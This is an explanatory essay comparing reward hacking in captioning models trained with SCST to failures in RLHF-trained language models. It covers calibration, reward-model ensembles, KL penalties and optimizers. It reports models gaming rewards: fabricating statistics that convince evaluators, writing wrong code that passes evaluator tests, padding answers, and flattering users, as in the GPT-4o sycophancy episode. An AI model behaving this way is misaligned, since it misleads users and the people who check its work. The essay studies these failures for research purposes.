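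The models invented evidence for wrong answers before and after RLHF, but evaluators found it more convincing afterwards. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The arguments also contradicted themselves less often. Wrong programs became harder to read, and many passed every test the evaluator wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The original model's wrong program for the same problem passed more than twice as many, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

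As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed rewards probably caused the other models' answers to become more misleading. However, the study used small models and strict time limits, and experts with more time might catch more of the errors.

Captioning models invent objects for a partly similar reason, since CIDEr penalises a plausible but wrong guess only slightly. The rewards in this experiment also depended only loosely on whether an answer was true, so a wrong answer that looked right could score as high as a correct one.

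Anyone who looks at the picture can spot a captioning error such as a missing bench, so human ratings could expose what the metric missed. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted most of the wrong answers even with the passage in front of them. The reward in RLHF imitates human judgment, so a model that learns to exploit it may also learn to fool the people who would check the results.

### Overconfidence

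A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration error is usually measured by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. It is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

A small example shows why reinforcement learning can damage calibration. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the evidence available to the model makes the first one correct 60% of the time. If the model gives the first answer a probability of p, the cross-entropy loss is

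−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.6, so confidence equals accuracy. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

This is highest at p = 1, so the ideal model always gives the first answer with complete confidence, even though it is right only 60% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) develops a general theory along these lines. The theory predicts good calibration after cross-entropy training, on questions like those in the training data. It gives no reason to expect good calibration after RLHF, but doesn't rule it out.

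Models can also become overconfident when the reward doesn't depend on human preferences. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, with a reward based on whether the answer was correct. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the paper's measure of calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model became more accurate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on small models and found that rewarding correctness alone led to the most overconfidence.

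The same sharpening occurred in captioning. After SCST, one of Rennie and colleagues' models was more confident even in a caption that misdescribed the picture, though the researchers did not test calibration.

RLHF adds a second cause, which could not arise with captioning metrics because captions don't state how sure the model is. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took two copies of the same answer and added a high confidence score to one and a low score to the other. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when the answer was one that had been rejected in the original preference data.

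This bias affected the finished model less than one might expect. Leng and colleagues asked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to answer questions directly and state its confidence, both before and after ordinary PPO training. The last two columns below show the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which equals the average stated confidence if the model is overconfident in every group.

| Dataset | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Calibration error, before | Calibration error, after | Implied confidence, before | Implied confidence, after |
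|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 12.2% | 11.0% | 86.1 | 88.4 | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| SciQ (science) | 87.3% | 91.1% | 9.3 | 6.8 | 96.6% | 97.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.8% | 76.4% | 20.8 | 17.3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.1% | 46.5% | 46.1 | 42.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |
| Object counting | 48.3% | 49.1% | 50.5 | 50.8 | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Professional knowledge | 48.0% | 50.5% | 43.1 | 40.8 | 91.1% | 91.2% |

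Leng and colleagues write that PPO made calibration worse, but this model's calibration error fell on four of the six datasets. Its implied confidence rose by less than two points on each of the six, and on those four its accuracy rose more than its confidence did. The model was already badly overconfident before reinforcement learning.

Other results suggest that RLHF is only part of the problem. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found no significant loss of calibration from applying RLHF to a model already trained to follow instructions. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the open language model Olmo2 at successive stages after its initial training on raw text, and found that each kind of later training made calibration worse.

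Tan and colleagues also used the original model, before this later training, to supply the confidence for the finished model's answers. On a set of trivia questions, this cut Olmo2's calibration error from 21 points to 3 and a Llama model's from 17 to 3. On harder questions, the original models were badly calibrated too, with errors of more than 20 points.

Another cause, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), is that instruction-tuned models are overconfident when they assess their own answers. Test design may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Captioning models rewarded for helping a reader answer questions have the same incentive to guess.

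### Did broken grammar return?

Ungrammatical output, such as captions of which nearly half end in "with a", mostly did not return in RLHF under standard conditions. Singhal, Kirk, Wen and their colleagues describe answers that are too long, too similar or misleading, but still readable. Even the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues deliberately overoptimized were still understandable.

The KL penalty is probably one reason padding returned in RLHF and nonsense did not. A 20-word string of repeated phrases had an estimated divergence of about 60, so a similar string of 100 tokens would have one of about 300. At the penalty strength of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the penalty would subtract 12 points of reward, while their models gained less than one point over all of training. Nonsense would have to raise the reward model's score by more than 12 points to make up for this. The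 penalty for fluent padding is much smaller, because the starting model already considers each word fairly likely.

Captioning models trained with SCST had no such penalty. When Singhal and colleagues removed the penalty from their length reward, answers in the RLCD experiment grew from 98 to 163 tokens and their win rate fell from 64% to 51%, about the same as the supervised model's. The researchers suspect the penalty had been preventing repetitive text, but they did not count repetitions.

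The reward model may also help prevent broken sentences. It usually starts as a copy of a language model and processes the whole answer, so it is more likely to detect a sentence that stops halfway than a formula that counts word sequences. But its training pairs come mostly from fluent models, and learned caption metrics have given high scores to shuffled words when their training data included no damaged captions. A reward model's scores for nonsense may be no more reliable. Testing which protection matters more would require removing the KL penalty, keeping the reward model and counting the broken sentences.

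### Sycophancy

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) defines sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Typical cases are agreeing with a false claim, confirming a wrong calculation or praising a bad plan.

The best-known case is an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

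The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had produced good results when tested separately. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

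OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the model's sycophancy, and none of the release tests measured it. The automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user results. The trial was not an independent check, because it measured the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged.

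Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model agree with users' mistakes more often. For a prompt that contains a mistake, let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over the answers that correct the user. For the ideal model under a KL penalty, the share of agreeing answers changes by

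p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Suppose agreeing answers score 0.5, correcting answers score 0, and β is 0.25. Then m₁ is e², or 7.4, and m₀ is 1. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training will agree 76% of the time afterward. One that agreed only 1% of the time, because it was sure of the facts, will agree 7% of the time. If correcting answers score 0.5 higher instead, the first model's rate drops from 30% to about 5%. Training on the reward can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers score higher.

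Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor sycophantic answers by adding a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, picking the best of N answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its supervised starting point.

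So reward models preferred the correction on most prompts. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found similarly mixed results in three sets of human preferences. People chose the more validating answer somewhat more often, but ties were common, and the strongest preferences for agreement were often in cases where the user was right. Human preferences reward flattery only in some cases, but a model can learn to flatter in those cases.

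### Why references could not reward flattery

Captioning references are written before anyone uses the model, so the reward never depends on what a user believes. If a user shows the model a photograph of a husky and remarks that it is a wolf, and the references use the word "dog", the caption "a wolf in the snow" gets the same low score it would have received without the remark. If the references wrongly use the word "wolf", the model learns to output "wolf" for every user. Training on this reward therefore cannot teach the model to adapt its answer to the user.

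The bias that Shapira and colleagues describe depends on the user. The same raters may reward whichever answer agrees with the prompt, whether the prompt favours a policy or opposes it. A dataset that covers both sides of a debate therefore doesn't remove the bias.

Captioning models learned to conform to the typical reference writer, so they left out details that only one writer in five had mentioned, and their captions for the same picture were similar. A model trained with RLHF that conforms to the user gives different answers to the same question, depending on who asks.

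Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since someone with a mistaken belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects this kind of rating, so the GPT-4o episode fits the conjecture, but it can't confirm it because OpenAI changed too many things at once.

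### Did anyone see it coming?

The resemblances are easy to see in hindsight, but there is little sign that RLHF researchers used captioning to predict the failures. Singhal and colleagues cite no captioning papers in their study of length. They only briefly mention earlier reinforcement learning on language, writing that it did not use preference-based rewards and so faced "different issues".

Summarization provides the clearest link between captioning and RLHF. Wen and colleagues cite the summarization model that Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained on ROUGE with SCST, the captioning algorithm, as an earlier example of reward hacking. They contrast its summaries with their own models' answers because the summaries were barely readable, so anyone could see that something had gone wrong. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues measured the limits of optimizing ROUGE alongside those of optimizing their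 reward model.

The forecasts that RLHF researchers do cite came from outside captioning research. Wen and colleagues cite a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for the worry that people might wrongly believe they controlled an AI system. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* takes the term "sycophancy" from AI safety work published in 2021 and 2022.

Captioning researchers' warnings were about metrics. Anderson and colleagues gave one in 2016, and by 2019 Li, Chen and Liu doubted that any formula could cover everything that makes a caption good. A reader who agreed could easily have concluded that human judgment should replace the formula, as it does in RLHF.

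## Which fixes carried over to RLHF?

Most captioning fixes have a counterpart in RLHF, but few of the RLHF versions came from captioning. The KL penalty has the clearest connection, because the work that brought it to neural sequence models was partly a response to MIXER. The other RLHF fixes came from general machine learning or from practical problems with reward models.

| Fix in captioning | Counterpart in RLHF | Origin of the RLHF version | How well it works in RLHF |
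|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy training first | KL penalty | Control theory, partly in response to MIXER | Keeps text fluent but allows fluent exploits |
| Cross-entropy mixed into reinforcement learning | Pretraining mix | Added to restore lost skills | Restores most of them |
| End marker counted in the metric | Low reward if the end token is missing | Reinvented for another reason | Makes answers end, but doesn't check that they are complete |
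| Several metrics combined | Ensembles of reward models | General machine learning | Reduces reward hacking, except where the models share an error |
| Score retrained on exploits | New preferences collected during training | Earlier work on human feedback | Helps on some tasks, but can't correct the raters' own biases |
| Length penalties | Length corrections | A response to length bias in preference data | Reduces padding but not overoptimization |

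### From warm starts to the KL penalty

SCST relied on a warm start from cross-entropy training to keep captions close to human language, but nothing in its objective keeps the model near that starting point during reinforcement learning.

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) objected that in MIXER and similar methods, reinforcement learning overwrites what the model has learned from data. They considered this a problem when the reward is incomplete or flawed, and cited the original CIDEr paper to support the point that hand-crafted rewards often can't be fully trusted.

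Their remedy came from KL control, a branch of the mathematics of steering systems that behave partly at random. They kept a frozen copy of the supervised model and trained another copy to maximise

E[r(τ)]/c − KL(q ‖ p)

where τ is a sequence, r is its reward, q is the model in training and p is the frozen copy. A larger c gives the reward less influence.

Jaques and colleagues tested this on melodies, with rules of music theory as the reward. In the supervised model's melodies, 63.3% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated run, compared with 0.03% or less in all three versions of the new method. When they trained a model on the rules alone, it drifted until the frozen copy gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what random choice among the 38 options would give. Listeners preferred the new method's melodies to the supervised model's but heard none from the model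 trained on the rules alone, so the study doesn't show how much staying close to the frozen copy improved the music.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to RLHF and credited Jaques and colleagues. They trained GPT-2 to continue stories and summarize texts, using the same penalized reward that InstructGPT later used. They wrote that the penalty preserves variety, keeps the text within the range where the reward model is reliable, and keeps the stories coherent, which was necessary because the labelers judged only style.

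Without it, and with a classifier of positive reviews as the reward, one of their continuations began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". They got similar gibberish with a bonus for keeping the word probabilities spread out. The classifier was a trained network, so a learned reward is not enough to prevent nonsense. A reward model trained on human preferences might resist it better, because the classifier had learned to recognise positive reviews, not good writing.

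The penalty then became standard, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) still starts from the method of Ziegler and colleagues. Ziegler and colleagues cite MIXER and the summarization model that Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained with SCST, but not the SCST paper itself. RLHF therefore borrowed the penalty from control theory, through work that criticized the training methods used in captioning.

The right strength for the KL penalty, β, depends on the task and the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, such as 10 for cheerful stories. At each step, β rose by up to 2% if the divergence was too high and fell by up to 2% if it was too low. Lambert reports that most current implementations keep β fixed. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models. Ouyang and colleagues found that values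 around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, while 0 and 2 both did poorly.

### What the penalty cannot prevent

The penalty depends on how unlikely an answer was under the starting model, which is a weak indicator of whether the answer is good. An exploit that was already fairly likely under the starting model therefore receives almost no penalty.

Suppose 8% of the starting model's answers contain lists and the reward model favours lists. Raising the share to 50%, with no other change, requires a divergence of only

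0.5 log(0.5/0.08) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.92) ≈ 0.61

With β at 0.05, this lowers the average reward by 0.03. By the earlier estimate, a 100-token string of nonsense has a divergence of about 300, which would lower the reward by 15. Gao and colleagues make the same general point, that a very small but well-aimed change can substantially alter a model's behaviour while keeping the divergence small.

Jaques and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their method to molecules, written as strings of characters. The reward favoured molecules that were valid, resembled drugs and were easy to make. The trained model tended to write simple molecules with many carbon atoms. An overall score for resemblance to drugs fell from 0.678 to 0.417, even though it was part of the reward. Jaques and colleagues explain that simple strings scored well on the other parts of the reward and that the starting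 model already assigned carbon a high probability.

Ziegler and colleagues saw a more extreme example when a programming error reversed the reward. Training then pushed the model towards text that labelers would rate lowest, while the penalty kept the output fluent. The labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only such text, whatever the opening of the story.

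The penalty also may not improve quality at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that it raised the proxy reward at a given distance, but they saw no gain in quality. PPO also slows the drift from the starting model by limiting the size of each update. Gao and colleagues found that this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, but they could not explain why.

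The penalty also discourages long answers. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) notes that the expected penalty grows with each token, which could prevent a model from learning to reason at length. If the divergence averages 0.02 per token and β is 0.05, a 200-token answer loses 0.2 points of reward and a 5,000-token answer loses 5. This should discourage padding too, but the models that Singhal and colleagues trained with a KL penalty still wrote much longer answers than before.

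### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

Captioning researchers also tried to preserve what a model had learned by adding the cross-entropy loss on human captions to the reinforcement learning loss. InstructGPT's full objective has a similar term:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

π₀ is the starting model, z is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, and γ sets the weight of the second part. Maximising log π(z) is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss on z.

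The two mixtures have different purposes. The human captions gave the model examples of the task it was being rewarded for, whereas Ouyang and colleagues added general text because RLHF had made the model worse at other tasks, as measured by several public benchmarks. They call this decline an alignment tax. They cite no earlier mixed loss where they introduce the method.

The mix reduced the performance losses on every benchmark Ouyang and colleagues tested, and on one of them, HellaSwag, the model did better than GPT-3. It still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading comprehension tests, DROP and SQuADv2. For the two reading tests, they found a value of γ that reversed the decline with little loss of reward. A stronger KL penalty lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored either score. Measuring the divergence from GPT-3 instead of from the fine-tuned starting model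 gave similar results.

This is probably because training applies the KL penalty only to the model's answers to customers' prompts, so the penalty does not directly protect skills that those prompts seldom require. The pretraining mix covers a much wider range of text. Labelers liked the answers about equally well with and without the mix, so there is little sign that it reduced reward hacking.

### Penalties for a missing ending

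In captioning, counting the end marker as a word meant that a caption no longer gained reward by ending in "with a". RLHF code also treats the end of an answer specially, but for a different reason.

Ziegler and colleagues required each story continuation to contain a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens, and each summary to contain a line break between its 55th and 75th. Text that failed this requirement received a fixed reward of −1. For the comparisons, they cut each text at the full stop or line break, which made the labelers' task more natural.

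*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces Stiennon and colleagues' work on Reddit summaries, describes a version of the fix that uses an end token. The reward model outputs a score at every token, but it is trained only on the score at the end token, so the others are meaningless. In one example, the earlier scores ranged from about −7 to 0.24, and the score at the end token was 0.65. A summary without an end token has no valid score, so the code assigns it −1. The original model's summaries always ended with the token and stayed under 48 tokens, which the paper gives as a reason to suspect that Stiennon and colleagues did the same.

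Penalising unfinished answers is now common. Lambert recommends scoring answers only at the end token and penalising those that run too long. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* gives truncated answers a large negative reward, such as −10. The penalty deters a model from leaving answers unfinished only if finished answers usually score higher. In the reproduction, the smallest reward model's scores went down to about −5, so a poor finished summary could score lower than an unfinished one, which received −1.

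This RLHF penalty would not have prevented the broken captions, because it checks only for an end marker, and "A tall building with a clock tower with a" has one. The reward model has to detect whether the last sentence is complete.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* traces the −1 penalty to Ziegler and colleagues, who cite no source for it. RLHF researchers seem to have arrived at it independently of captioning research.

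### Ensembles of reward models

Liu and colleagues added CIDEr to SPICE, hoping that each metric would penalise captions that exploited the other. In RLHF, researchers usually combine several reward models trained on the same preferences. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how much this helps.

They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, with different seeds, to get 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing factually correct news summaries.

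The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Training a language model against one of them made the reward models disagree even more.

Before combining the scores, Eisenstein and colleagues had to put them on a common scale. Preference data only determine the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt. One model might score them 1 and 2 and another 11 and 12, and both would have the same training loss. A median of these scores would be meaningless, so the researchers added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

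They then compared two kinds of ensemble, each with five reward models. The members of a pretraining ensemble came from different pretraining runs, while those of a fine-tuning ensemble shared one pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning. They used a larger reward model to compare the best Reddit summaries with those of the supervised model. Summaries chosen by a pretraining ensemble won 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model.

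In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This was most common with single reward models, but it also happened in many runs with fine-tuning ensembles. With pretraining ensembles, it happened only with the smallest reward models. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones. PaLM 2, a language model, was not trained on that data, and its judgments of the answers indicated more reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues used no human raters, so the true extent of the hacking is uncertain.

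Several exploits survived even in the pretraining ensembles:

- About 8% of the helpful-assistant answers in the preference data contained lists, whether people had preferred them or not. After training, about half of the model's answers did.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they shared with the post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

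An ensemble helps when its members make different errors, but all the members favoured these features. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it for text far from the training data, where all the members may be wrong in the same way. They contrast their findings with a more optimistic study by Coste and colleagues, which used simulated rather than human preferences.

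Adding SPICE to CIDEr had a similar limit, since models trained on the sum could still produce captions ending in "in a". But Liu and colleagues chose two metrics with known and different weaknesses, while reward models trained with different random seeds differ only by chance. Eisenstein and colleagues cite general research on ensembles, not captioning's combined metrics, so this fix also came to RLHF from outside captioning research.

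Running five separate reward models takes a lot of compute, and later work has tried to reduce it. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews methods that give one shared network several output layers, add a small set of trainable weights for each ensemble member, or average the parameters of several models into one. It reports that separate sets of added weights worked better against reward hacking than separate output layers. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that ensembles do better when their members share less. Ensembles that use less compute may therefore lose some of the variety that makes an ensemble useful.

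### Collecting new preferences during training

Ziegler and colleagues kept their reward model up to date by asking people to compare the current language model's outputs throughout training. They retrained the reward model 19 times, each time from scratch on all the labels collected so far.

New comparisons brought no benefit on the story tasks, where people preferred a model trained with them about as often as one trained on comparisons of the original model's text. They did help with summaries, where people preferred the resulting model 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.

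But the summarization models had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% in their news summaries. Labelers chose these summaries over human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. They preferred an even simpler method, copying the first three sentences of the text.

Copying made summaries more accurate, because copied sentences are usually true. Ziegler and colleagues judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the copying model accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a supervised model. But they suspected that some labelers checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied text, and the fast pace of labeling had made this shortcut hard to detect.

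New preference labels can correct a reward model's error only if the raters notice it. If the raters have the same bias, more labels make it stronger. The captioning researchers who retrained CLIP on exploits avoided this problem because they always treated the human-written caption as the better one. The 2025 simulation of iterated RLHF found that retraining reduced overoptimization, but it could not reveal this problem because it treated its simulated raters as correct.

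Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting preferences in batches. People compare outputs from the current model, the researchers train a reward model and then the language model, and the cycle repeats. This is simpler than updating everything at once and leaves time to check the labels. They cite a 2016 study of dialogue that reached similar conclusions, and they took the method of learning from human choices from a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. The captioning studies that retrained CLIP on exploits date from 2024, so retraining the reward model appeared in RLHF first.

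### Length corrections

In RLHF, a simple length correction subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward. Rafailov and colleagues tested this kind of correction on a 2.8-billion-parameter model using DPO, which trains directly on pairs of answers.

The corrected model won more often when the comparisons were adjusted for length, but it did worse than ordinary DPO at small divergences from the starting model. Its quality still rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and the decline may even have been worse. Length was therefore only one of the features the model could exploit.

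Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well an answer's length predicted the increase in its probability from training. Length was a better predictor for smaller models, and for models of every size when the limit on divergence was tight. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or little freedom to change. If so, a stronger KL penalty could make the length problem worse, even though the penalty adds up with every token.

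Without references to set a target length, a charge per token discourages useful explanations as well as padding.

### What did not carry over

Guo and colleagues restricted their captioning model to word sequences from a list, but none of the RLHF methods described here does this. Their 4-gram list left an average of 56 possible words at each step, which was workable because COCO captions are short and alike. A chat model also has to write code, unfamiliar names and other languages, and useful text of these kinds often contains sequences that no list would include.

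Guo and colleagues' other constraint is closer to current practice. It requires each word to have a minimum probability under a separate language model. The KL penalty also discourages improbable words, but it lowers the reward instead of banning them, so the model can still learn to use an unusual word if that word raises the reward enough.

Rewarding consensus with reference texts, as CIDEr does, did not carry over either. CIDEr was already of little use for stories, and most requests to a chat model are at least as open-ended. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a method for tasks that lack enough supervised data and where a programmed reward is a poor substitute for the real goal.

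In InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues still use human-written answers to train the starting model, and they shift the reward scale so that these answers score zero on average. The shift changes every score by the same amount, so it does not reward a new answer for resembling the human-written ones.

### The optimizer: from SCST to ReMax, RLOO and GRPO

The closest match between captioning and RLHF is in the training algorithm. PPO normally uses a second large network to predict the reward, and this prediction serves as the baseline. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, proposed a simpler method for RLHF. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it, the baseline is the reward for the model's greedy answer. The gradient for a sampled answer y is then

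(r(y) − r(greedy answer)) ∇log π(y)

*ReMax* uses SCST's gradient, with a reward model in place of CIDEr. Its abstract credits REINFORCE and calls the method's way of reducing noise "new", but Rennie and colleagues had used the same baseline for captions seven years earlier.

Other methods sample several answers to the same prompt and compare them. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) uses the average reward of the other answers as the baseline for each one. *Back to Basics* (2024), the paper that proposed it for RLHF, cites *ReMax*. GRPO subtracts the whole group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) compares ReMax, RLOO and GRPO.

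In this invented example, five sampled answers have the rewards in the first column below, and the greedy answer has a reward of 0.7. The other columns show how strongly each method pushes the model towards an answer, or away from it if the number is negative.

| Reward | Greedy baseline (SCST, ReMax) | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.375 | −1.5 |
| 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
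| 0.6 | −0.1 | +0.125 | +0.5 |
| 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.375 | +1.5 |

The answer with a reward of 0.6 becomes less likely under the greedy baseline and more likely under RLOO and GRPO. The greedy baseline and RLOO give the same gradient on average, because neither baseline depends on the answer it is applied to. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, which only scales RLOO's numbers by a constant, here 0.8, so it differs from RLOO mainly in dividing by the standard deviation.

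*PS-PPO* (2026) reports that RLHF now typically uses the average reward of several answers as its baseline. It also criticizes giving every token in an answer the same credit, as SCST did. In many answers, the final reward becomes predictable well before the end, so the later tokens carry less information about it. *PS-PPO* therefore cuts answers short at random points when it updates the model, but it sometimes keeps the later tokens because a model may correct itself near the end.

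Liang returns to captioning to compare GRPO directly with SCST. He argues that a single greedy caption is an unreliable baseline if the model is unstable, because the caption may itself be poor.

A better baseline does not protect against a flawed reward. It reduces noise in the gradient, so training raises the reward more efficiently, whether through better answers or exploits. Xing and colleagues trained a captioning model with GRPO and a KL penalty, and it still learned to praise its own captions.
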